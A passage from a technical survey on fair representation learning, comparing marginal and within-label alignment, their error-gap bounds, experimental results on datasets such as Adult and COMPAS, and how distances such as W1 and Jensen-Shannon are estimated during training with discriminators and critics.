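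In the counterexample, the within-label W1 is M, since every prediction in group 1 is a distance M from 0. The repaired bound is therefore 4M², which is above the true gap of M². Neither constant in the bound can be smaller in general. If everyone's label is M in one group and −M in the other, and the model predicts M for everyone, the gap is exactly 4M². If everyone's label is M, and the model predicts −M in one group and a slightly higher value in the other, the gap is almost exactly 4M times the difference between the two predictions.

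The penalties act on the representation Z, so a designer needs the bound in terms of Z. If the head's slope is at most L, the within-label W1 between predictions is at most L times the within-label W1 between representations. With TV the slope doesn't matter:

error gap ≤ 4M² × [TV(labels) + average within-label TV between representations].

The mistake in the theorem undermines any method that matches only the mean prediction at each label. Chi and colleagues' training methods avoid this problem because they compare whole distributions of representations and labels.

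### The part that depends on the labels

The first term can be large on real data. The table uses the label counts that Chi and colleagues give for Adult and for COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffend within two years. The labels in both datasets are 0 or 1, and the models' outputs lie between 0 and 1, so no error gap can exceed 1.

| Dataset | Label rates | TV(labels) | Printed first term, M = 1 | Printed first term, M = ½ | Repaired first term, M = ½ |
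|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31.2% / 11.4% | 0.199 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| COMPAS | 38.3% / 52.3% | 0.140 | 1.12 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

With the labels coded as 0 and 1, M is 1 and the first term as printed is larger than any possible gap, so the bound is uninformative even if the second term is zero. Subtracting ½ from every label and prediction lowers M to ½ without changing any errors. This divides the first term by four, and the repaired version halves it again.

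Even so, perfect within-label alignment on Adult guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.20. That is a weak guarantee, since a model that always predicts ½ has an error of 0.25 in both groups.

The actual gap is usually smaller. With perfect within-label alignment, the two groups have the same error at each label, e(y). For yes-or-no labels, the equalised-odds formula from the screening example then applies, with squared errors in place of error rates:

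error gap = |p₀ − p₁| × |e(1) − e(0)|.

If an aligned model on Adult had an error of 0.30 for high earners and 0.08 for everyone else, its gap would be 0.199 × 0.22, or about 0.04.

The label term limits the size of the remaining gap, but it doesn't imply that a gap must remain. A model that always predicts ½ has no gap, because its error is the same for everyone. Chi and colleagues prove a related result for when the labels are quantities. If the groups' labels have the same mean and the same mean square, any constant prediction gives the groups equal errors.

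### An experiment that matched only the means

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried matching means between women and men on Dutch census data, where the task was to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. To make the label rates more unequal, they removed half of the positive examples among women, so that 20% of women and 62% of men in the training data had positive labels.

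They started with an ordinary model and retrained its head with the penalty

λ × sum over both labels of (mean score in group 0 − mean score in group 1)².

For comparison, they also aligned the whole distribution of scores within each label. The equalised-odds gap in the table measures how much error rates differ between the groups among people with the same label. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The calibration gap measures how much the difference between the average score and the true label rate varies between the two groups.

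| Method | AUROC | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.896 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| Means matched, λ = 1 | 0.896 | 0.051 | 0.22 |
| Means matched, λ = 10 | 0.889 | 0.082 | 0.28 |
| Means matched, λ = 100 | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.41 |
| Whole distributions aligned | 0.881 | 0.024 | 0.24 |

The penalty equalised the groups' mean scores, as intended. Before retraining, the means differed by 0.041 among people with a negative label and by 0.028 among those with a positive one. With λ at 100, both differences were 0.000 in the training and test data. But the error rates became slightly less equal, and the calibration gap nearly doubled. Aligning the whole distributions, rather than only their means, cut the equalised-odds gap by more than half, with about the same loss of AUROC.

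Parikh and colleagues explain that the penalty affects only the mean of each group's score distribution, not its shape. The shape matters because a threshold selects the people who score above it. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half 0.8, the means are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

The experiment used one dataset and three training runs, and it measured equalised odds rather than the gap in squared error, so it does not directly test Chi and colleagues' theorem. The counterexample already refutes that theorem, and the experiment shows that the same weakness can appear in an ordinary trained model.

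### Smooth predictors and individual fairness

Zhao bounds the gap differently, using *individual fairness*, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. Zhao defines it as a limit, ρ, on the slope of the predictor. For this bound, a group's error is the average absolute difference between prediction and label.

The proof treats the error |h(X) − Y| as a function of the input and the label together. If the input moves by a distance a and the label by b, the error changes by at most ρa + b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(ρ² + 1) times √(a² + b²), the straight-line distance moved. The error therefore has a slope of at most √(ρ² + 1), and the duality formula for W1 gives

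gap in absolute error ≤ √(ρ² + 1) × W1 between the groups' joint distributions of X and Y.

For example, if ρ is 2 and the joint distance is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.22. The same argument works with Z in place of X if ρ is the slope of the head. The bound also holds for squared error if the right-hand side is multiplied by 4M, where labels and predictions lie between −M and M.

Unlike the repaired bound, this one doesn't require a separate comparison for each label, which is useful when the label is a quantity and few people share the same value. But it has a similar limit, because moving one joint distribution onto the other also moves the labels, so the joint distance is at least W1(labels). On Adult, the bound on the absolute-error gap can't fall below 0.199, however well the encoder aligns the groups.

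Zhao discusses the result simply in terms of the distance between the groups, and the training method based on it penalises only the distance between their representations, without the labels. The proof doesn't support leaving out the labels. In the medical spending example with unequal group sizes, the two groups' inputs have identical distributions, but their average absolute errors are £200 and £1,800.

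Zhao tested the method on law school records, limiting the predictor's weights to keep its slope down. Averaged over five runs, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative prediction distributions fell from 0.296 in a network trained without the penalty to 0.048 at the highest of four penalty weights. The error gap fell from 0.011 to 0.006, and the overall error barely changed, from 0.034 to 0.035. The penalty removed 84% of the difference in predictions but only about 45% of the error gap, and at the two lowest penalty weights the gap didn't shrink.

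## Choosing which distributions to match

A penalty can compare the two groups' representations as a whole, or separately among people who share a true label. *Marginal alignment* gives Z the same distribution in both groups, whatever the labels. *Within-label alignment* gives Z the same distribution in both groups among people with a positive label, and also among people with a negative label. (A third option, joint alignment, matches the distribution of representation and label together.)

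If the groups have equal label rates, within-label alignment implies marginal alignment. If the rates differ, the two conflict, and within-label alignment is usually better for a team that cares about errors.

### What each kind guarantees

A classifier flags a person when Z falls in some region E, so the share of group a that it flags is P(Z in E | A = a). Marginal alignment makes this probability the same in both groups for every region. Any classifier built on Z therefore satisfies demographic parity.

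Within-label alignment makes P(Z in E | Y = y, A = a) the same in both groups for each label y and every set E. When E is the set of Z values that a classifier labels positive, this probability is the true positive rate for y = 1 and the false positive rate for y = 0. Any classifier built on Z therefore satisfies equalised odds.

Both proofs assume the same head and threshold for everyone. If the alignment is only approximate, the remaining TV bounds the violation. Parikh and colleagues point out that the converse fails, because a classifier can satisfy either criterion at its own threshold even if the representations don't match.

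A useful representation can't have both kinds of alignment when label rates differ. Suppose within-label alignment holds, and let q₁ and q₀ be the distributions of Z among people with positive and negative labels. The whole distribution in group a is then

p_a × q₁ + (1 − p_a) × q₀,

and subtracting one group's distribution from the other's leaves (p₀ − p₁) × (q₁ − q₀). This is zero only if the label rates are equal or q₁ equals q₀. In the second case, Z has the same distribution for ill and healthy patients, so it can't help to tell them apart.

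### What marginal alignment costs

Let s₀ and s₁ be the shares of the two groups that a classifier flags. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its label rate and the share flagged. If half of a group is ill and the program flags 30%, for example, it must miss at least 20% of the group. By the triangle inequality,

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − s₀| + |s₀ − s₁| + |s₁ − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + |s₀ − s₁| + Err₁,

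where Err₀ and Err₁ are now error rates. Rearranging this gives a bound that Zhao and Gordon proved:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − |s₀ − s₁|.

The last term is the *parity gap*, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Marginal alignment reduces it to zero, so the two error rates must add up to at least the difference in label rates. At least one group then has an error rate of half that difference or more.

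In the screening example, the label rates differ by 30 points. The equal-flagging version's error rates of 22% and 14% add up to 36 points, just above the 30-point minimum. The perfect program can have no errors because its parity gap is also 30 points. On Adult, a marginally aligned classifier's error rates add up to at least 0.199, about twice the minimum of 0.10 for the squared error of models that can output scores between 0 and 1.

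In the 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon show that the bound is tight. Given the best unconstrained classifier for each group, they construct a randomised classifier that satisfies demographic parity with the lowest possible error. With more than two groups, the minimum error has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it.

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, but doesn't determine how the errors divide between the groups. Suppose a patient's illness and group can both be determined from the screening program's inputs, so that an ordinary network makes no errors. A marginally aligned network could flag 35% of each group, for an error rate of 15% in both. It could also flag 50% of each group, with no errors in group 0 and a 30% error rate in group 1. Both reach the minimum sum of 30 points. If group 0 is larger, however, the second has the lower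 overall error, so training would favour it, and alignment would widen the error gap from zero to 30 points.

To flag 50% of group 1, the encoder has to give some healthy patients in that group the same representation as ill patients, while never doing so in group 0. Parikh and colleagues similarly object that marginal alignment can require a model to treat similar patients differently because of their group. An encoder may therefore need to use group information to produce a representation that hides it.

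### Zhao and Gordon's breakdown of the error gap

Zhao and Gordon also prove an upper bound on the error gap, which they present as the positive side of marginal alignment:

error gap ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV + D.

The noise terms n₀ and n₁ are the lowest error rates any classifier can reach in groups 0 and 1, respectively. TV is the total variation distance between the groups' input distributions. D is how often the two groups' best classifiers disagree, measured in whichever group gives the lower rate.

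In their proof, Zhao and Gordon first compare a classifier with each group's best classifier instead of with the true labels, which changes each group's error by at most that group's noise. Replacing one group's best classifier with the other's then adds at most D to the bound on the error gap, and replacing one group's distribution with the other's adds at most TV. They conclude that if there is no noise and the best classifiers are close, matching the groups' representations is enough to make their error rates close.

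The theorem also holds with Z in place of X, but then the other terms depend on the encoder too. An encoder that discards information to match the groups can increase the noise. It can also give the same Z to people whose labels are mostly positive in one group and mostly negative in the other, which increases D.

The right-hand side is always at least the difference in label rates. Each group's label rate differs from the share that its best classifier flags by at most the noise, and those two shares differ by at most TV + D. On Adult, the bound therefore can't guarantee a gap below 0.199 for any encoder. The favourable case, with matched representations, little noise and similar best classifiers, requires the groups to have nearly the same label rate.

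Zhao and Gordon tested marginal alignment with a discriminator on the Adult dataset. They report the sum and difference of the two groups' error rates, and the separate rates in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Penalty weight | Error, men | Error, women | Error gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.195 | 0.080 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
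| 50 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The highest weight cut the parity gap by 85% but the error gap by only 3%, and it raised both groups' error rates. At a weight of 5, the error gap narrowed slightly only because women's error rate rose by more than men's. Since the penalty helped neither group, these results are a poor argument for using marginal alignment to equalise errors.

### The gap that within-label alignment leaves

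Within-label alignment avoids this minimum error because it allows a parity gap, a difference between the shares flagged in the two groups. Under equalised odds, the gap equals |p₀ − p₁| times the difference between the true and false positive rates. Zhao and colleagues use this to show that the gap is never larger than a perfect classifier's.

An error gap can remain, and its size is the one from the screening example:

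error gap = |p₀ − p₁| × |FNR − FPR|.

In the Adult dataset, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women are labeled as high earners. Suppose an aligned model has a false negative rate of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups. Its error rate is then 0.16 for men and 0.09 for women, a gap of 0.07, because a larger share of men are high earners, whom the model misclassifies more often.

Ordinary training tends to produce this imbalance when positive labels are rare, since missing a large share of a small class adds little to the overall error. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the usual prediction loss with one based on the *balanced error rate*, which they define as FNR + FPR. In practice, they weight each training example by the inverse of its label's frequency. They prove that

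error gap ≤ |p₀ − p₁| × (FNR + FPR) + 2 × (equalised-odds gap),

where the equalised-odds gap is the larger of the groups' differences in true and false positive rates.

Equalising FNR and FPR removes the gap but can make everyone worse off. If lowering the threshold in the Adult example brought both rates to 0.18, the error rate would be 0.18 for men and for women.

Something similar happened in the trial on Adult. The error gap stayed at around 0.12 for the ordinary network and for every alignment method with an ordinary prediction loss, including within-label alignment. With the balanced loss and the highest penalty weight, the gap fell almost to zero, but the summed error rose considerably. On COMPAS, where 47% of labels are positive, the balanced version lost less accuracy than the other alignment methods.

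Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gaps on Adult to the dataset having twice as many men as women. But group sizes don't appear in the formula, and the scarcity of positive labels seems a better explanation. Label rates differ by 0.196 between the groups in their version of the data, so a gap of 0.12 under exact equalised odds would mean the false negative rate was about 0.6 higher than the false positive rate.

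### Both kinds on five datasets

Parikh and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison, training 1,800 models on five tabular datasets in September 2026. They built their aligned encoders from *normalising flows*, invertible networks that allow the probability of a given output to be calculated. The designer can therefore compute the distance between groups from fitted probabilities instead of relying on a discriminator.

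They trained each model three times from different random seeds, under four sets of label rates: the natural ones, equal ones, and two in which they removed 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. The table shows average results with 50% removed. Each cell lists the results for the ordinary network, marginal alignment, and within-label alignment, in that order. The last column gives the range over the three seeds for within-label alignment, taken from a separate table in the paper's appendix.

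| Dataset | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Equalised-odds gap, within-label, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.07–0.08 |
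| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.12 |

Marginal alignment nearly eliminated the parity gap on every dataset, but it widened the equalised-odds gap on all of them except COMPAS. On the Dutch census data, it cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, while the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

In the paper's main table, within-label alignment reduced the equalised-odds gap on four of the five datasets and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. The exception, Communities & Crime, has only 400 test examples, and its results vary widely between seeds.

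The results by seed are much less favourable to within-label alignment. On Adult, its equalised-odds gap is 0.41 to 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the headline table, and is worse than with no penalty. On Dutch census and Taiwan credit, it shows no clear improvement over the ordinary network. The two tables agree on the ordinary and marginally aligned networks and conflict only on within-label alignment, and the paper doesn't explain why.

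One clue comes from *probes*, fresh classifiers that Parikh and colleagues trained to recover the group from the finished representation. Among people with the same label on Adult, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.55 in the headline table, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but 0.78 to 0.83 in the results by seed. The groups were therefore poorly aligned within labels in the seed-by-seed models, so the guarantee of equalised odds didn't apply to them. These models may come from a different configuration, since the headline table uses the settings with the lowest probe scores. Two other tables in the appendix support the headline figures, but the conflict makes the size of the benefit uncertain. It also shows how badly a within-label penalty can perform when it fails to align the groups.

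The results also depend on the threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. With a threshold of 0.5, marginal alignment on Adult has an equalised-odds gap of 0.06 rather than 0.40, because the model flags hardly anyone in either group. On the Dutch census data, the gap is still 0.22, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary network.

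None of the 2,040 evaluations in the study had a summed error below Zhao and Gordon's minimum, and in some the error was far above it. On the Dutch census data with natural label rates, the summed error was 0.70, while the minimum under marginal alignment was about 0.3. The study doesn't report the difference between the groups' error rates, so it gives no direct evidence on which kind of alignment narrows the error gap more.

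### Differences in severity

A label such as "ill" can cover different cases. Suppose 80% of the ill patients in group 0 have mild disease, while 80% of those in group 1 have severe disease, perhaps because their doctors diagnose them later. If an encoder records severity, the TV between the two groups' ill patients is 0.6, and a within-label penalty pushes the encoder to remove that difference. To do so, it must either discard severity or represent mild cases in one group the same way as severe cases in the other. Parikh and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it matters most if doctors will use the representation for more than the original yes-or-no prediction.

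One reply to this objection is that marginal alignment is no better, so the objection is no reason to prefer it. A team could also use a weaker penalty, or leave the representation alone and adjust the decision thresholds. If the data record severity, the team could align the groups within each level of severity, although each comparison would then include fewer patients.

### Calibration

A score is *calibrated by group* if it means the same thing in every group: among people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% have a positive label in each group. Within-label alignment conflicts with this when label rates differ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in group a with representation z has a positive label are

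[p_a / (1 − p_a)] × [q₁(z) / q₀(z)].

Within-label alignment makes the second factor the same in both groups, but the first still depends on the label rate. On Adult, the first factor is 0.45 for men and 0.13 for women, so a representation that implies a 50% chance of high earnings for a man implies only a 22% chance for a woman. The head's only input is z, so it gives both people the same score, which is wrong for at least one group.

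In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, within-label alignment widened the calibration gap, but marginal alignment widened it more on all five datasets. On Adult, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.15 with within-label alignment and to 0.23 with marginal alignment. On Dutch census, it rose from 0.22 to 0.23 and 0.44, respectively.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar show that calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates once a threshold turns them into decisions. Calibration therefore conflicts with aligning the whole distribution of scores, and a team that needs only fair yes-or-no decisions may be able to avoid the conflict. A team that knows each person's group at prediction time could also restore calibration by putting the groups' different odds back into the scores. But the groups would then have different error rates at any common threshold, which would defeat the purpose of the alignment.

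A score that means a 50% risk for one patient and 22% for another is dangerous if a doctor reads it as the patient's risk. If the system only decides whom to call in for a further test, equal error rates may matter more than whether a score means the same risk for every patient.

Marginal alignment remains reasonable when label rates are nearly equal, when the aim is equal selection rates, or when one of the populations has no labels. It may also suit a team that distrusts its labels. For example, if doctors have systematically missed a disease in one group, within-label alignment equalises error rates measured against those faulty diagnoses.

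### When label rates change after training

A disease can become more common in one group after a hospital has trained its model. If the distribution of inputs stays the same among that group's ill patients and among its healthy ones, the distribution of Z within each label doesn't change. Within-label alignment therefore still holds, and so does equalised odds.

Marginal alignment breaks when the label rate changes in one group, because each group's marginal distribution is a mixture of the distributions for its ill and healthy patients. If the label rate in one group rises by 10 percentage points, that group's distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.1 times the distance between its ill and healthy patients. Representations that are more useful for diagnosis lose more alignment because they separate these patients more.

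Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal label rates and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal label rates. Under marginal alignment, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under within-label alignment, the equalised-odds gap stayed low, falling from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32 as the label rates diverged.

Even under within-label alignment, the error gap can change when label rates change, since it is proportional to the difference in label rates between the groups. If the share of high earners among women in the Adult example halved to 5.7%, the gap would grow from 0.07 to 0.09 with no change in the model. Calibration also deteriorates when label rates shift, with or without a penalty. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) work out which standard fairness criteria hold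 exactly under such changes. They propose estimating each group's new label rate and then choosing new decision thresholds, which avoids retraining the model.

### Whether alignment can improve accuracy at all

An encoder computes the representation Z from the input X, so Z can't contain more information about the label than X does. If a model is used on the same kind of data it was trained on, alignment can at best preserve the information that a well-trained ordinary network could use.

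Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue for a stronger conclusion in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call alignment *effective* if it removes group information that an ordinary network would encode, and *harmless* if it loses no information about the label. Their theorem is that alignment can't be both when training and test data have the same distribution. They reason that an ordinary network encodes group information only if it helps to predict the label, so removing it must lose information about the label.

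The proof assumes that a representation with the same distribution in both groups can't depend on group-related features, which isn't true in general. Suppose half of each group is ill, and the illness shows up as a high blood reading in women and a low one in men. An encoder can use the patient's sex to interpret the reading and output only the diagnosis. That output has the same distribution in both groups and loses no accuracy, even if an ordinary network's representation would reveal the patient's sex. Some accuracy loss is unavoidable only in certain cases, such as when label rates differ and the ordinary network has a summed error below the minimum that marginal alignment allows.

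Their experiments nevertheless support the practical warning. They trained 660 models on medical images, across eleven combinations of dataset and group attribute. When training and test data came from the same distribution, alignment with a discriminator left accuracy in both groups about the same or lower. Within-label alignment showed the same pattern.

They then damaged the training data for one group and tested on undamaged data. They blurred half of that group's positive images in one version, deleted half in another, and mislabelled half as negative in a third. Alignment improved accuracy for the affected group only with the blurred images, and only where a classifier could easily use the original images to tell the groups apart. It helped little with deleted or mislabelled examples, and it reduced accuracy for both groups where they were hard to tell apart.

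A penalty is most likely to improve accuracy for the worse-off group when the training data contain a misleading difference between groups that won't exist when the model is used. Jones and colleagues note that this is hard to verify because it requires unbiased test data, and a team that had such data could train on them instead.

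## Computing the distance during training

A team has only samples from the distributions it chooses to match. Training works on batches, which are small random subsets of the data, and adjusts the encoder after each one. Chi and colleagues used batches of 512 people on the Adult dataset. On average, such a batch contains about 346 men and 166 women, and only 19 of the women are high earners. Training must use each batch to estimate both the distance and its gradient, which shows how to move each person's representation to make the distance smaller.

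### What a batch reveals about each distance

The obvious approach is to give each person in the batch an equal share of their group's probability and then apply the definition of the distance. Statisticians call the result a *plug-in* estimate.

The plug-in estimate is useless for TV when Z varies continuously. Two samples then almost surely have no point in common, even if both come from the same distribution. The event "Z is one of the values in group 0's sample" has probability 1 in that sample and 0 in the other, so the estimated TV is 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that this estimate is not consistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the true value as the sample grows.

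The plug-in estimate of W1 approaches the true value as the sample grows. Sriperumbudur and colleagues compute it from the duality formula. For a finite sample, this is a linear program whose size depends on the number of people, not the number of features.

Its accuracy does depend on the number of features, d. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that with n people per group, the error shrinks like 1/√n for a single feature, but for d above 2 they guarantee only n^(−1/d). *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) traces this rate to a 1968 result by Dudley, who also showed that a sample can't approach a distribution with a density any faster. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out that the error of an ordinary average, by contrast, shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. At the W1 rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as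 many people, which is 1,024 times as many for 10 features and about 10^18 times as many for the 60 features in Chi and colleagues' Adult encoder.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* explains the slow rate with a covering argument that places a ball of radius r around each of the n sampled points. Each ball has volume proportional to r^d, so the balls miss much of the distribution unless r is at least roughly n^(−1/d). The mass outside the balls has to move at least r to reach a sampled point.

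Suppose both groups have the same distribution, with 60 independent bell-curve features of standard deviation 1, and a batch has 100 people from each. The true W1 is 0, but a person's closest match from the other group in the batch is typically about 9 away in straight-line distance, so the plug-in W1 is at least about 9. If one group then shifts by one standard deviation on one feature, the true W1 rises to 1, while the plug-in W1 rises by less than 0.1 on average.

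Rychener and colleagues prove that batch estimates of such distances are never too low on average, and are too high on average whenever the groups share a distribution that isn't concentrated at a single point. Weed and Bach show that the estimate also stays close to its average, so different batches can give similar but wrong estimates.

The distance may be easier to estimate for real representations than in this example. Weed and Bach prove that how fast the error shrinks with sample size depends on the data's intrinsic dimension. If five underlying quantities smoothly determine all 60 features, halving the error takes about 32 times as many people.

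### Estimating TV with a classifier

The plug-in estimate fails because TV is a maximum over all events, including those that pick out individual people. The usual remedy is to search only the events that a neural network, called the discriminator, can represent. Each event has the form "the discriminator outputs group 0". A network of moderate size can't easily single out every person, but a large one trained for a long time on the same people can memorise them, and the estimate then fails for the same reason.

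The discriminator's error rate has no useful gradient, because it changes only when the prediction for someone crosses the decision boundary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) replace it with squared error in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, and Chi and colleagues use cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the discriminator outputs a probability for each group, and its loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the person's true group). A discriminator that always gives each of two groups a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

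This replacement changes which distance the penalty measures. Let p and q be the densities of Z in the two groups, and let each group make up half the data. Chi and colleagues prove that the best discriminator outputs the true probability of each group given what it sees, which here is p/(p + q) for group 0. Its loss is

−½ × (average of ln[p/(p + q)] in group 0) − ½ × (average of ln[q/(p + q)] in group 1).

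Writing m for the mixture (p + q)/2, each fraction is half of p/m or q/m, so the loss equals ln 2 − JS, where

JS = ½ × (average of ln(p/m) in group 0) + ½ × (average of ln(q/m) in group 1).

This is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which runs from 0 for identical groups to ln 2 for groups that don't overlap. An encoder that raises the best discriminator's loss is therefore lowering JS, not TV. The two are related by

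TV²/2 ≤ JS ≤ (ln 2) × TV.

To prove this, let t be the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities given z. It is 0 where the groups are equally likely and 1 where z determines the group. The average of t over the mixture is TV. JS is the average of φ(t), the amount by which the best discriminator's expected loss at z is below ln 2. Because φ is convex, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = ln 2, it is at most t × ln 2, which gives the upper bound. It is also at least t²/2, and the average of t² is at least TV² by Jensen's inequality, which gives the lower bound.

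The range between the bounds is wide. Suppose the best discriminator's loss is 0.673, so that JS is 0.02. TV is 0.03 if 3% of each group is perfectly identifiable and everyone else is indistinguishable, but 0.2 if the discriminator can be 60% sure about everyone. Both cases fit this loss, which is close to what guessing would give. Per unit of TV, cross-entropy also penalises the first case about seven times as heavily as the second, so it acts more strongly on features that clearly identify a few people than on faint differences that affect everyone.

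A real discriminator is worse than the best one, so on fresh data ln 2 minus its loss tends to understate JS. Unequal group sizes also change the baseline loss. On Adult, where about two-thirds of the people are men, a discriminator that ignores Z can reach a loss of 0.63. Weighting the examples so that each group counts for half makes the formulas above hold again.

Squared error has a simpler relation to TV. With balanced groups coded 0 and 1, one minus four times the best squared error is the average of t², which lies between TV² and TV. Kim and colleagues chose squared error to avoid training a separate discriminator for each comparison, which would take a lot of computation because their five yes-or-no attributes define 32 subgroups. Their version needs only one discriminator, but it aligns predictions rather than representations.

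### Why the gradient can vanish

Like TV, JS stays at its maximum for groups that don't overlap, however far apart they are, so the best discriminator gives the encoder no gradient.

A discriminator doesn't have to be perfect for this to matter. Put everyone in group 0 at z = 0 and everyone in group 1 at z = 1, and let the discriminator give group 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w(z − ½))), where w is its steepness. The gradient on a person in group 0 is w times the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong group. With w = 4, that probability is 12% and the gradient is 0.48. With w = 20, the discriminator is nearly certain and the gradient is 0.0009. Further training makes the discriminator steeper and the gradient smaller still. So the penalty can be weakest when the groups are furthest apart, and a better discriminator makes it weaker. (This is separate from the instability that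 comes from updating two networks in turn.)

### Estimating W1 with a critic

For W1, the second network is a *critic*, which approximates the best function f with slope at most 1 in the duality formula. In the example with groups at 0 and 1, the best critic is a straight line, and its gradient is the same size whether the groups are 1 or 100 apart.

The slope limit is essential because a critic with ten times the slope gives a distance estimate ten times as large. There are three common ways to impose the limit.

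After each update, *weight clipping* resets any weight outside the range [−c, c] to the nearer endpoint. This method is simple and limits the slope, but the limit depends on the size of the network and is rarely 1.

A *gradient penalty* adds a term to the critic's objective that grows as the critic's slope moves away from 1, usually measured at random points between members of the two groups. This sets the right scale but doesn't guarantee that the slope stays within the limit everywhere, because the penalty applies only at the sampled points. It also makes each update slower, because it requires differentiating the slope itself. The version that also penalizes slopes below 1 becomes arbitrary once the groups match, because every critic, even a flat one, then gives a distance of zero.

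*Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Each layer then has a slope of at most 1 in straight-line distance, and if the activation functions also have slopes of at most 1, so does the whole network. This bound holds for every input, but the layers rarely all stretch the same direction most, so the network's slope may be well below 1, which would make its estimate of W1 too low.

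### What a penalty weight of 50 means

Chi and colleagues clipped the critic's weights. Their critic for the Adult dataset has one hidden layer of 60 units with the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They give a "weight clipping norm" of 0.005, which appears to be a limit on each weight.

If one feature changes by 1, the input to each hidden unit changes by at most 0.005, and that unit changes the output by at most 0.005 × 0.005. Over all 60 units, the output changes by at most

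60 × 0.005² = 0.0015.

Since Chi and colleagues measure distance by adding up the coordinate differences, this is also the limit on the critic's slope. The critic's estimate is therefore at most 0.0015 × W1. A penalty weight of 50, used in one of their Adult runs, acts like a weight of at most 50 × 0.0015 = 0.075 on the true W1. If 0.005 instead limited the overall norm of each layer's weights, the effective weight would be even smaller.

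The same calculation for all five of their datasets gives very different results.

| Dataset | Hidden units | Clipping value | Slope limit | Most that λ = 50 can mean for true W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 60 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.075 |
| COMPAS | 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.25 |
| Communities & Crime | 100 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Law School | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Medical Insurance | 7 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 14 |

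The same λ can allow a penalty a thousand times as strong on Law School as on Communities & Crime. A larger λ can even allow a weaker penalty. Chi and colleagues plot training runs with λ = 50 on Adult and λ = 5 on COMPAS, where the effective limits are 0.075 and 0.125. Their penalty weights are therefore not comparable across datasets, and a team that copies one also needs the critic's width and clipping value to reproduce the penalty's strength. Reporting λ times the slope limit would make the settings easier to compare.

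Clipping also restricts the shape of the critic. The critic reaches the slope limit only where all 60 units are active and their slopes have the same sign, and there f is a straight line. A straight line detects only a difference in means. To respond to a difference in spread, the critic has to bend, so some units must be inactive or offset others, which keeps the slope below the limit. A clipped critic may therefore understate the differences that matching means would miss.

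### Whether critics measure W1 at all

The evidence from image generation is discouraging. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) examines generators that train against a critic. Several kinds of critic failed to approximate the distance between the underlying distributions, and approximating the distance between batches more closely made the generated images worse. The paper attributes part of the problem to the number of samples that W1 requires. It also finds that the batch distance has false minima, which score well without matching the true distribution, and connects them to clustering.

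Some of these problems are specific to images, where pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, but the sampling problem is more general. In the 60-feature example, the batch distance was about 9 for identical groups, and it is proportional to the spread of the features. An encoder could lower it by compressing each group into tight clusters, which discards information without making the groups more alike. A critic that trains across many batches and can't fit each one exactly avoids some of this noise. So a more exact solution for each batch isn't necessarily a better penalty, and the critic's output is safer as a training signal than as a measurement of W1.

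### Sorting

If Z is a single number, W1 needs no critic. Take two groups of five patients, with predicted spending in thousands of pounds:

- group 0: 6, 1, 9, 4, 2
- group 1: 3, 5, 2, 6, 4

Sort both lists and pair them by rank.

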